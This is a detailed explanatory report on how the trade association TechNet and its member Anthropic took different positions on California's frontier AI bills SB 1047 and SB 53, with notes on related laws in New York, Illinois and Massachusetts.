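# TechNet and Anthropic: when a trade association and its member disagree on state AI bills

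## What TechNet is and how Anthropic came to belong to it

TechNet is a US trade association, a group that companies in an industry fund to lobby and speak for them. Its staff work in Washington and in the state capitals. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, became a member in June 2024. Within three months, TechNet had opposed SB 1047, a California Senate bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and Anthropic had given it qualified support. In 2025, Anthropic endorsed the bill's successor, SB 53, while TechNet asked for changes. Both bills dealt with frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose AI models. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

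The disagreement is easy to misreport because several trade associations with overlapping members lobbied on the same bills, sometimes in joint letters, and individual companies also wrote to lawmakers.

### Members and services

TechNet calls itself a national, bipartisan network of technology CEOs and senior executives, but companies hold the memberships and their executives take part. In a March 2026 court brief filed with three other associations under the joint name Industry Trade Associations (2026), TechNet said it had more than 100 member companies with over five million employees. These companies vary widely. TechNet's *Member Announcements* include the ticket marketplace StubHub, the fitness app Strava and the e-commerce company Shopify, and Anthropic joined in the same batch as Rover, an online marketplace for dog walkers and pet sitters. Most members do not train frontier models,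 so a bill that regulates only frontier developers affects them, if at all, as customers of those developers.

Members pay mainly for lobbying. According to TechNet's *Benefits of Membership*, its state team worked on 808 bills in 2025 across the 50 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico, and its position prevailed 87 percent of the time. Eight regional executive directors and one deputy do this work from Austin, Boston, Chicago, Denver, Harrisburg, Olympia, Sacramento and Tallahassee, with contract lobbyists in the states TechNet considers most important. That is about 90 bills a year for each of the nine, which leaves time for little more than a letter and a few meetings on many of them. The success rate is also hard to interpret, because TechNet does not define "prevailing" there. Most bills in most state legislatures die on their own, so an association that opposes many bills will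 often win by default.

A separate team in Washington lobbies Congress and the administration. Members receive a weekly report on priority bills and can attend a monthly meeting on federal policy, which usually includes a conversation with someone from Congress or the administration. TechNet also sells more direct access to policymakers. It brings executives to Washington each spring for a day of meetings, runs lobby days in state capitals, and holds an annual conference for state legislators. The 2025 conference, in Orlando, brought together 22 policymakers and nearly 120 representatives of member companies. TechNet's political action committees, the funds through which US organisations give money to candidates, support state and federal legislators. A communications staff places stories with reporters and publishes newsletters for officials.

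TechNet says its lobbyists argue for "member-endorsed positions". This cannot mean that every member endorses every position, since Anthropic has disagreed with TechNet on state AI bills.

### The AI developers who joined

TechNet announced on 24 January 2024 that OpenAI had joined, along with the data company Scale AI, the identity-verification firm Socure and the autonomous-trucking company Stack. At the time, Linda Moore, TechNet's president and chief executive, described TechNet as the leading US organisation working with lawmakers so that AI rules "enhance our global competitiveness, address risks, and benefit all Americans". TechNet announced Anthropic's membership on 6 June 2024, while SB 1047 was before the California legislature.

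The Anthropic announcement is typical of its kind. TechNet introduced the company as "an AI safety and research company", and Moore looked forward to working with the new members on policies to help the country "win the next era of innovation". The announcement doesn't mention SB 1047 or any other bill, and nothing in it suggests that either side expected a disagreement or that Anthropic had set conditions on what TechNet could argue on its behalf.

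Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024) gave a commercial reason for joining: as companies grow and get drawn into debates in Congress, they want a group like TechNet to support them and help fight bills they dislike. The article covered five more members that TechNet announced on 1 October 2024, including Cohere, which develops AI models for businesses. Axios noted that new AI regulation might apply to Cohere. Anthropic's reasons for joining may have been different, and the announcement does not give them.

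Other members have frontier models or hope to build them. In June 2026, TechNet's Executive Council included Kent Walker, who runs global affairs and legal matters at Google, and David Zapolsky, who has the equivalent job at Amazon. It also included people from Intuit, Etsy, Box and Nasdaq, and at the end of that month TechNet named Mamoon Hamid, a venture capitalist at Kleiner Perkins, as the council's chair. TechNet says Reflection joined in April 2026. In the announcement, TechNet described the company as building "frontier open intelligence", meaning powerful models that anyone can obtain, but this describes Reflection's aims and is little evidence of whether it has crossed the threshold in SB 53. TechNet's announcements and council list do not show whether Meta, Microsoft or xAI are members.

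It is also unclear whether Anthropic was still a member in late 2026. TechNet published no release about a departure between the end of June and the middle of September that year, but this is weak evidence because TechNet does not seem to announce departures. Its older *Member Announcements* show that it reached 100 members in 2022. It has announced more than 30 new members since, yet in 2026 it still gave its size as "more than 100". Some members have probably left without an announcement, although "more than 100" would also be accurate if none had.

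Other signs are mixed. TechNet (2026) thanked ten executives for lobbying alongside it at that spring's Washington event, including Walker, Zapolsky and OpenAI's Chris Lehane, but none were from Anthropic. But TechNet also backed Anthropic in court for much of 2026. In February, after a contract dispute, the Department of War (the secondary name of the Department of Defense) moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. TechNet and three other associations filed briefs supporting Anthropic, and in August TechNet welcomed a ruling that the designation was unlawful.

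TechNet had reasons to do that whether or not Anthropic was a member. In their June brief, the Industry Trade Associations (2026) argued from the position of government contractors, many of which use Claude in what they sell to the government. In the March brief, they expressly declined to defend Anthropic's contract positions or to give a view on any particular AI safety restriction. The court case therefore shows that TechNet and Anthropic could work on the same side two years after SB 1047, but not that Anthropic was still a member.

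### Groups often mistaken for TechNet

In September 2026, *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reported that Anthropic was leaving a different trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI). ITI had asked Congress to drop three bills on the export of chips and chipmaking equipment, all of which Anthropic supported. Readers could easily mistake this for a departure from TechNet, but the article contains no information about Anthropic's standing there.

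ITI is a Washington-based association that works globally, and Curi names Google, OpenAI and Nvidia among its members. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a non-profit international association, more than fifty years old, of communications, technology and internet firms. It has also been active in litigation. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) lobbies in Sacramento for employers in every industry, not just technology. Chamber of Progress is a technology trade association, not a chamber of commerce. Its members include Google, Apple, Amazon and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025).

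These memberships overlap a good deal. Google belongs to TechNet, ITI and Chamber of Progress, and OpenAI belongs to at least TechNet and ITI. So when three associations oppose a bill, they may represent far fewer separate companies than the sum of their membership totals.

### How a position goes on the record in California

An organisation that wants to influence a California bill sends a letter stating its formal position to the bill's author and to the committee that will hear it. The positions relevant here are support, support if amended, oppose unless amended, and oppose. Before the hearing, the committee's staff write an analysis that explains current law, the changes the bill would make, and the arguments, and ends with lists of the organisations in support and in opposition. These lists usually give only names. Some analyses put the conditional positions under their own headings,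 while others include organisations that oppose a bill unless amended in the general opposition list, with or without a note. A company is listed only if it sent its own letter, so TechNet's members are not listed just because TechNet is.

An organisation that takes a "support if amended" position promises to support a bill if its author makes stated changes. An organisation that takes an "oppose unless amended" position opposes the bill as written and names the changes that would end its opposition. Two organisations could ask for the same amendments under these two labels, but if the author refused, the first would only withhold its support, while the second would want legislators to vote no.

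An organisation that takes an "oppose unless amended" position gives the bill's author a list of changes it wants. If the author accepts them, the organisation by convention withdraws its opposition and becomes neutral, and it sometimes goes on to support the bill. An organisation that simply opposes a bill has offered no such terms, so an author who weakens the bill to please it may get nothing in return. An "oppose unless amended" position can still be close to outright opposition if the requested amendments would remove the main part of the bill, and the only way to tell is to read the amendments listed in the organisation's letter.

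TechNet's headlines, like others, tend to omit the conditions attached to its positions. On 23 May 2024 it published a release with a headline about urging Congress to oppose the American Privacy Rights Act, a federal bill on personal data. According to the summary underneath, TechNet wanted members of the committee to oppose the bill "unless substantive changes are made". Less than three weeks later TechNet signed a joint letter asking Congress to write a single national privacy standard into the same bill, and on 26 June it wrote again before the committee's expected vote on amendments. TechNet would have had less reason to keep proposing text if it had only wanted to defeat the bill.

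That joint letter is a coalition letter to lawmakers, which several associations sign and one of them has usually drafted. Such letters save work and make support or opposition look broad. TechNet leads some and joins others. In September 2024 it led a group of technology organisations in asking the House of Representatives to pass the CREATE AI Act, whereas the privacy letter came from an existing alliance called the United for Privacy Coalition. Signers commit only to the shared text, so each may hold further views that it left out because another signer would not accept them.

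The associations that sign can change from one document to the next, even on the same subject. On 4 March 2026, TechNet, CCIA, the Software & Information Industry Association and the Business Software Alliance wrote to President Trump about the dispute with Anthropic. When the Industry Trade Associations filed their first brief in the case nine days later, ITI had joined and the Business Software Alliance was not included. The member companies signed neither document. A coalition letter doesn't show which members agreed, objected or paid no attention, so a company that wants its own view on the record has to send its own letter.

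## SB 1047 in 2024: the coalition's opposition and Anthropic's qualified support

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 to prevent catastrophes involving the most powerful AI models. Legislators amended it repeatedly between March and August 2024. The changes made Anthropic more supportive of the bill, but TechNet still opposed it.

### What the bill would have required

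The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on the same scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other comparably grave harms. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

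Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests, the conditions for a shutdown, and the measures that would keep the model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the full one to the state's Attorney General on request. The shutdown duty covered only training runs and copies under the developer's control, not copies that others had downloaded.

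Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. The developer also had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. Under a "know your customer" rule, cloud companies had to collect identifying information from customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill also protected employees and contractors from retaliation if they told the state about dangers.

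A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations updating the computing thresholds. The Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million. These penalties would have applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also have asked a court for an injunction before any harm occurred.

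The coalition first opposed a stricter version of the bill. As the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) explained before a hearing on 2 April, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably rule out the model having, or coming close to having, a hazardous capability. The developer had to certify the determination under penalty of perjury and send it to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but had to follow more safeguards.

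### The coalition's opposition before Anthropic joined

TechNet and seven other associations sent their first joint letter on SB 1047 on 26 March 2024, ten weeks before TechNet announced Anthropic's membership. Ronak Daylami of CalChamber signed for the group, which also included CCIA, and the list of signers named Dylan Hoffman for TechNet. The letter's heading read "Oppose – as amended March 20, 2024". The date identifies the version of the bill, and the coalition did not list amendments that would end its opposition.

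The associations mainly argued that the federal government was already dealing with the subject. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was writing testing guidelines, which California's rules might contradict. The associations also said the bill required developers to establish that a model was safe before training it, even though they couldn't test it until it was trained. They objected to holding developers responsible for what others did with their models, which they thought would discourage companies from releasing models for anyone to download and modify. They also said computing power was a poor measure of danger because a small model built for a harmful purpose could be more dangerous than a large one built with care.

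Wiener then replaced the mandatory safety determination with an optional exemption for models that met a similar test. On 8 May the coalition, now with ten signers and still including TechNet, sent another letter dismissing this as mostly a change of name. It accepted that other amendments were more substantial but thought some had made the bill worse, including one that allowed punitive damages and another that expanded the Frontier Model Division's duties.

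By 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) was considering a version that dropped the exemption and applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. Its staff still listed TechNet as an opponent, twelve days after the Anthropic announcement. The staff thought the critics exaggerated the burden. They wrote that developers already claimed to carry out risk assessments much like those in the bill, and that the bill didn't create a licensing system for AI.

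### What Anthropic asked for in July

In a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) took a "support if amended" position. The company said it did not support the bill as written. It promised its support if legislators made all its amendments, but said it "may or may not" support the bill if they made only some.

Anthropic's main objection was to enforcement before any harm had occurred. Under the July version, the state could sue a developer for large penalties just because its safety protocol fell short of the required standard. Anthropic thought nobody yet knew enough to set that standard. It said its own executives had spent months on the company's voluntary safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. A state agency with no experience of building frontier models might do worse,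 and developers would then have to follow bad rules.

Anthropic proposed relying on deterrence. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol but could decide what went into it. Before a catastrophe, the state could act only against a developer that failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe happened and weaknesses in the protocol contributed to it, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

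Anthropic and the coalition both objected to the Frontier Model Division, the perjury provision and the know-your-customer rules, and both warned that the bill might require safety findings before the necessary tests were possible. In July, neither TechNet nor Anthropic wanted the bill to pass as it stood.

Anthropic and the coalition disagreed on who should be liable when somebody misuses a model. Anthropic argued that a laptop manufacturer is not responsible when a terrorist uses its product to plan an attack, because it had no realistic way to prevent this. But AI developers can train a model to refuse, Anthropic said, so they have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. The coalition later compared the developer to the designer of a powerful engine, who should not have to answer for a dangerous car that someone else builds around it. This comparison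 is stronger for models that anyone can download, since the developer cannot supervise what people do with their copies, than for models that run on the developer's own servers, where the developer can monitor use and cut off a customer.

### Two replies to the August amendments

The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed a heavily amended bill in mid-August. Pluribus News reported that the changes removed criminal penalties for perjury, abolished the Frontier Model Division, and limited civil penalties to cases of harm or a threat to public safety. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the bill the legislature passed at the end of the month.

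| Anthropic's request in July | The bill as passed |
|---|---|
| Restrict enforcement before harm | Mostly met: the main penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions did not |
| Consider the quality of a developer's protocol when judging whether it took reasonable care | Met |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Met, but the Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers |
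| Remove a rule on uniform pricing for AI models and computing power | Met |
| Remove references to perjury | Met |
| Remove know-your-customer rules for cloud companies | Not met |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Not met: the deadline stayed at 72 hours |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections and leave out contractors | Not met |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Not met |

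On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new text was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he added that the company was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic thought companies like itself could manage the compliance burden. Of the bill's benefits, it saw the fewest drawbacks in requiring every large developer to adopt a safety protocol and be honest about it. Some companies had no protocol at the time, and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs. Anthropic also expected the liability rules to give developers a reason to make their protocols work and to invest in research on reducing risk.

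Anthropic's remaining doubts were mostly about enforcement. The Government Operations Agency could issue binding requirements for auditors, who would check whether a developer had complied with the whole bill, including its broad duty to take "reasonable care". The company worried that the state could use these audits to bring back the detailed supervision that legislators had just cut, and that the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions could lead to overreach. It again mentioned the know-your-customer rules, the reporting deadline and the whistleblower protections, but thought all these burdens were probably manageable if the state applied the law with restraint.

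Anthropic's letter stopped short of an endorsement. It did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, and offered a list of pros and cons to help inform his decision. The letter also did not change Anthropic's position from "support if amended" to support. Anthropic had promised its support only if legislators made every change, and they had not. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) correctly reported that Amodei's letter did not endorse the bill, and Fortune (2024) said Anthropic had become "more supportive". Later summaries were less careful. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open*, listed Anthropic as a supporter alongside Elon Musk, who had said that California should probably pass the bill.

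Two days after Amodei's letter, opponents circulated CalChamber's *Floor Alert*, a short notice of the kind that lobbyists send to legislators before a vote of the full chamber. In it, the coalition said "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. The coalition acknowledged the changes on perjury and on the timing of training but said they did not address most of its concerns. The alert identified CalChamber's partners only by their logos, so the letters before and after it are better evidence of TechNet's position.

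The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 on 28 August, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and the Senate gave final approval the next day. On 6 September, CalChamber (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill on behalf of 14 organisations, this time with TechNet named among the signers. The coalition repeated that the bill was fundamentally flawed and said the amendments had not significantly improved it. It said it would instead support an executive order or a bill the following year, perhaps based on NIST's new safety guidance.

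Parts of the coalition's veto request did not match the bill on Newsom's desk. The coalition said developers would have to give "unrealistic guarantees", but the final text required reasonable care. It warned that "critical harms" included automated phishing campaigns, but a cyberattack counted only if it hit critical infrastructure and caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also quoted a requirement that cloud companies assess whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model, which was the wording of the spring versions; the bill that passed said "train". This difference matters little in practice, but it suggests that the coalition was reusing passages from its earlier letters. Other complaints still applied, because the final bill kept the know-your-customer rules and still required a developer's protocol to address the risk that other people would modify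 its model.

Anthropic and the coalition judged the same amendments differently because they had wanted different things. Anthropic accepted that California could regulate frontier developers. Amodei wrote that national security risks might in theory belong with the federal government, but he doubted that Congress would act in time. His company objected to the bill's method, so amendments that softened enforcement addressed much of its concern. The coalition objected to a state regulating the development of the technology at all, as opposed to particular uses of it, and changing the penalties could not resolve that objection.

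Some opponents gave the amendments more credit. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) on 19 August, members of Congress acknowledged the effort to make the bill clearer and more flexible but still found substantial problems. In the R Street Institute's letter *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), a different group of opponents accepted that the bill's supporters had made changes in good faith. A day later, Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) announced a veto letter and named eight signers, not including TechNet.

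The timing explains how TechNet and Anthropic came to be on different sides, but not why they stayed there. Anthropic had no say as a member when TechNet signed the letters in March and May, and TechNet may have been reluctant to abandon its allies partway through a campaign. But TechNet signed the veto request three months after announcing Anthropic's membership and 16 days after Amodei's letter, when the bill had already changed a great deal. It could have left its name off; the Software & Information Industry Association and the California Manufacturers & Technology Association had signed both spring letters but were not on the September list, though CalChamber did not give a reason.

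### OpenAI, Google and Meta

TechNet's position was closer to that of another member, OpenAI. On the day Amodei wrote to Newsom, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and competition with China, and that a patchwork of state laws would drive engineers and companies out of California. In his view, states could still legislate on narrower matters, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). That is slightly unfair, since Kwon objected to giving state agencies authority over safety protocols for weapons risks. But unlike Anthropic, which had gone through the bill section by section,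 he proposed no amendments.

Google, also a TechNet member, expressed concerns in a letter to Wiener, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. So did Meta, whose membership in TechNet is unclear. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quoted Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, who said the bill would require developers "to meet standards that don't exist" and impose unrealistic obligations on companies that release open-source models. Meta released its own models this way, so the rules on modified copies mattered more to it than to Anthropic.

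Anthropic was in the minority among the frontier developers known to belong to TechNet. This doesn't show that OpenAI or Google wrote TechNet's position. OpenAI had been a member since January, but its letter opposing the bill came almost five months after TechNet first signed against it. OpenAI and TechNet may have influenced each other in private or reached the same view separately.

### The veto

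Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the Senate, he objected mainly to how it selected models (Newsom, 2024). A law that covered only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", he wrote, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, applying the same strict standards to a large model doing basic tasks as to one making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how their abilities were developing.

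The coalition had made the argument about size since March, but Anthropic had not. In August, Anthropic counted the threshold in the bill's favour because it spared smaller companies. Newsom did not mention the audits and injunctions that still worried Anthropic.

Newsom also rejected the coalition's central claim that the subject belonged to the federal government. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and said that developers must adopt safety protocols and bad actors should face clear and enforceable consequences. CalChamber (2024) thanked him for the veto and said it expected more work on AI standards in 2025. Newsom had already promised to work with the legislature on a replacement, and convened a group of experts whose report became the basis for SB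 53.

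## SB 53 in 2025 and the state bills that followed

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and Newsom's expert group published its final report in June. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks but doesn't set a safety standard their models must meet. It therefore left out much of what both Anthropic and TechNet's coalition had disliked in 2024.

### What SB 53 requires

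According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September, the bill has two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who trains, or starts training, a model above the 10^26 threshold. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

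Most duties concern "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

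A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does about them, whether it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

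Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

Every frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

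The whistleblower rules protect employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing safety risks. Developers may not stop them from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the disclosure rules to the Attorney General, or retaliate against them for doing so. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

### How legislators narrowed the bill

The Senate passed SB 53 37 to 0 in May, and the Assembly privacy committee approved it 10 to 0 in July. Legislators then weakened the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also cut the maximum penalty per violation from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the new threshold.

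In less visible changes, the Attorney General lost the power to redefine which developers the bill covered, and the Department of Technology will instead send the legislature recommendations each year. Risk assessments of internal models became confidential. Contractors lost whistleblower protection, and the committee's staff noted that this would leave out auditors and outside testers. The staff also pointed out that the audits had matched the expert group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

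The exclusion of contractors and the 15-day reporting deadline were both terms that Anthropic had sought in vain in 2024.

### The positions on record

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last amendments. It said the bill would legally require practices that it and several competitors already followed. It argued that without such a law, companies building ever more powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The bill also suited Anthropic commercially. Anthropic already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, so the bill would require little change from it and would stop rivals from disclosing less.

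KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back the bill. Amodei told KQED that he had seen a good idea in SB 1047 but worried that its precise tests would quickly go out of date.

KQED also reported that SB 53 still faced opposition from large business and technology groups, but those groups had taken different positions. The committee's staff listed Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association as outright opponents. They listed TechNet, CalChamber, CCIA and the Insights Association under "oppose unless amended". Saying only that TechNet opposed SB 53 therefore omits that its opposition was conditional.

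The staff warned that some organisations might not have had time to update their positions after the amendments of 5 September. This doesn't seem to apply to TechNet, which signed a joint letter with CalChamber and CCIA opposing the bill "as amended September 5th" and objecting to the new $500 million threshold and $1 million penalty.

Their tone was much softer than in 2024, when the coalition said no amount of clarification could fix SB 1047. They now thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" and listed the changes they still wanted. Those changes would have weakened the bill, especially on whistleblowers and enforcement, but developers would still have had to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. TechNet's condition therefore differed in substance from outright opposition.

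### Where Anthropic and the three associations disagreed

The associations first objected to the bill's focus on large developers. They wanted coverage to depend on a model's risk, and said small companies, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, could also build dangerous models. They quoted the governor's experts, who had cautioned against thresholds based on developer size. Anthropic praised the exemptions for startups and smaller companies, which it thought were less likely to develop powerful models. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic did not want to "even just be accused of stifling competition".

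The associations overstated the exemption. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million still has to publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and follow the whistleblower rules, although only large developers face the civil penalties. Few companies with so little revenue can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* suggested that Safe Superintelligence, a company without revenue, might be doing large training runs. DeepSeek is a good example only if its models exceed 10^26 operations, because otherwise the bill would not have covered it even without the revenue threshold.

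The associations may have believed their argument. They and Newsom had made a similar one against SB 1047, and Anthropic warned that SB 53's computing threshold might miss some powerful models. The argument also served the interests of large TechNet members such as Google, which would otherwise have duties that smaller rivals did not. Or the associations may have used it as a tactic, since a bill that placed heavier duties on startups would have had more opponents.

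CCIA's other letters make the tactical explanation more plausible for CCIA. In a May 2025 letter, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, CCIA and eight other signers complained that New York's AI safety bill would fall hardest on "upstart model developers". Four months later, CCIA complained that California was exempting small developers. TechNet did not sign the New York letter, so this inconsistency isn't evidence about TechNet's motives.

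The associations also wanted the bill to say that a developer has no duties for a model that an unaffiliated company has substantially modified. Anthropic didn't mention this in its letter, although it had disagreed with the coalition in 2024 over who should be liable when somebody misuses a model. The question mattered less in 2025 because SB 53 penalizes developers for failing to publish documents, report incidents or follow their own frameworks, not for the harm their models cause.

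On trade secrets, the associations objected to making developers send the state a summary of internal risks every three months, which they considered too frequent. They feared that criminals or foreign governments could steal the summaries. They also thought developers should not have to justify what they redacted from published documents. The bill already addressed some of this. A developer could propose another reasonable schedule, the summaries were exempt from public records requests, and the emergency office had to restrict which staff could see them. Anthropic, by contrast, said that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and that in its experience, sharing safety research "strengthens rather than weakens our work".

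The associations considered the whistleblower rules unnecessary because the law already protected employees who reported illegal acts or unsafe working conditions. They also thought "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective a test, especially in research, where colleagues often disagree about what is risky. Anthropic counted the protections among the bill's benefits. The governor's experts had given a reason for going beyond existing law: a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may endanger the public without doing anything illegal.

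Finally, the associations said a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error was excessive. They asked for a right to cure, which would give companies at least 60 days to fix a violation before the state could penalise them. They also wanted the state to pursue only material failures, and asked for more flexibility in the 15-day reporting deadline because a company might not know all the facts by then. The bill allowed developers to amend their incident reports, and the fine depended on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million. A right to cure makes sense for a missing document or a broken link, but less sense for a developer that has released a model without following its own safety framework, since it cannot undo the release two months later. Anthropic did not ask for a right to cure, and listed the penalties as a way to hold developers to their commitments.

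### Passage and signing

The legislature made no more amendments, so TechNet did not get the changes it had asked for. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on 12 September and the Senate gave final approval 29 to 8 the next day. Newsom signed it on 29 September. He told the Senate in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) that the law would strengthen the state's ability to monitor and respond to critical safety incidents. It took effect in January 2026.

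TechNet is not known to have asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 53, though it may have done so privately or in a letter that is hard to find. It did ask him to veto another bill that month. In *AB 56 (Bauer-Kahan) Social media* (2025), a letter dated 15 September, TechNet led a group asking him to veto a bill on social media warning labels. It also ran advertisements against AB 1064, which it said threatened students' access to AI learning tools, and thanked Newsom for vetoing it. TechNet may have cared less about stopping SB 53, or thought Newsom was certain to sign a bill based on his own experts' report.

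Other associations went further on SB 53. The Consumer Technology Association's *CTA Letter to Governor Newsom on AI Legislation* (2025), sent in August before the main amendments, asked for a veto if the bill reached Newsom unchanged. After he signed it, CCIA (2025) said it was still concerned about the combined effect of California's new technology laws. Neither statement shows what TechNet thought.

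### New York and Illinois

By the time California passed SB 53, New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The version it passed was stricter than SB 53. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, whatever their revenue, and prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

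Transformer reported that NetChoice and Chamber of Progress asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the act and other New York bills. TechNet's position on the RAISE Act is unclear. Its absence from the May letter could mean that it disagreed, wrote separately or had other priorities.

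Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with California's wording, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators then negotiated some stricter provisions back in, and she signed the act in December 2025. The final version applies to developers with revenue above $500 million and keeps the 72-hour deadline, but reduces the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

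OpenAI and Anthropic had disagreed about SB 1047, but IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reported that both supported the rewritten New York bill and welcomed having similar disclosure laws in two large states. Tech:NYC (2025), a New York trade association, also praised the alignment with California.

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register by then through a portal that New York opened on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

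Illinois went further than either state by requiring the independent audits that California had dropped. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as one of three states that have enacted frontier AI laws, and Chip Dispatch identifies the law as SB 315, starting in 2027. An outside auditor will check once a year whether a developer has followed its own safety framework and made the disclosures the law requires. OpenAI later presented the law as a model for other states, but that doesn't establish what OpenAI, Anthropic or TechNet asked for while the bill was pending.

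### Massachusetts

In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate added a stricter proposal to an economic development bill. *Senate No. 3224* (2026) would require large frontier developers to publish a report on their models' catastrophic risks at least every 180 days, hire an auditor each year to check that they are obeying the law, and hire outside evaluators at least every 120 days to judge independently how dangerous the models are.

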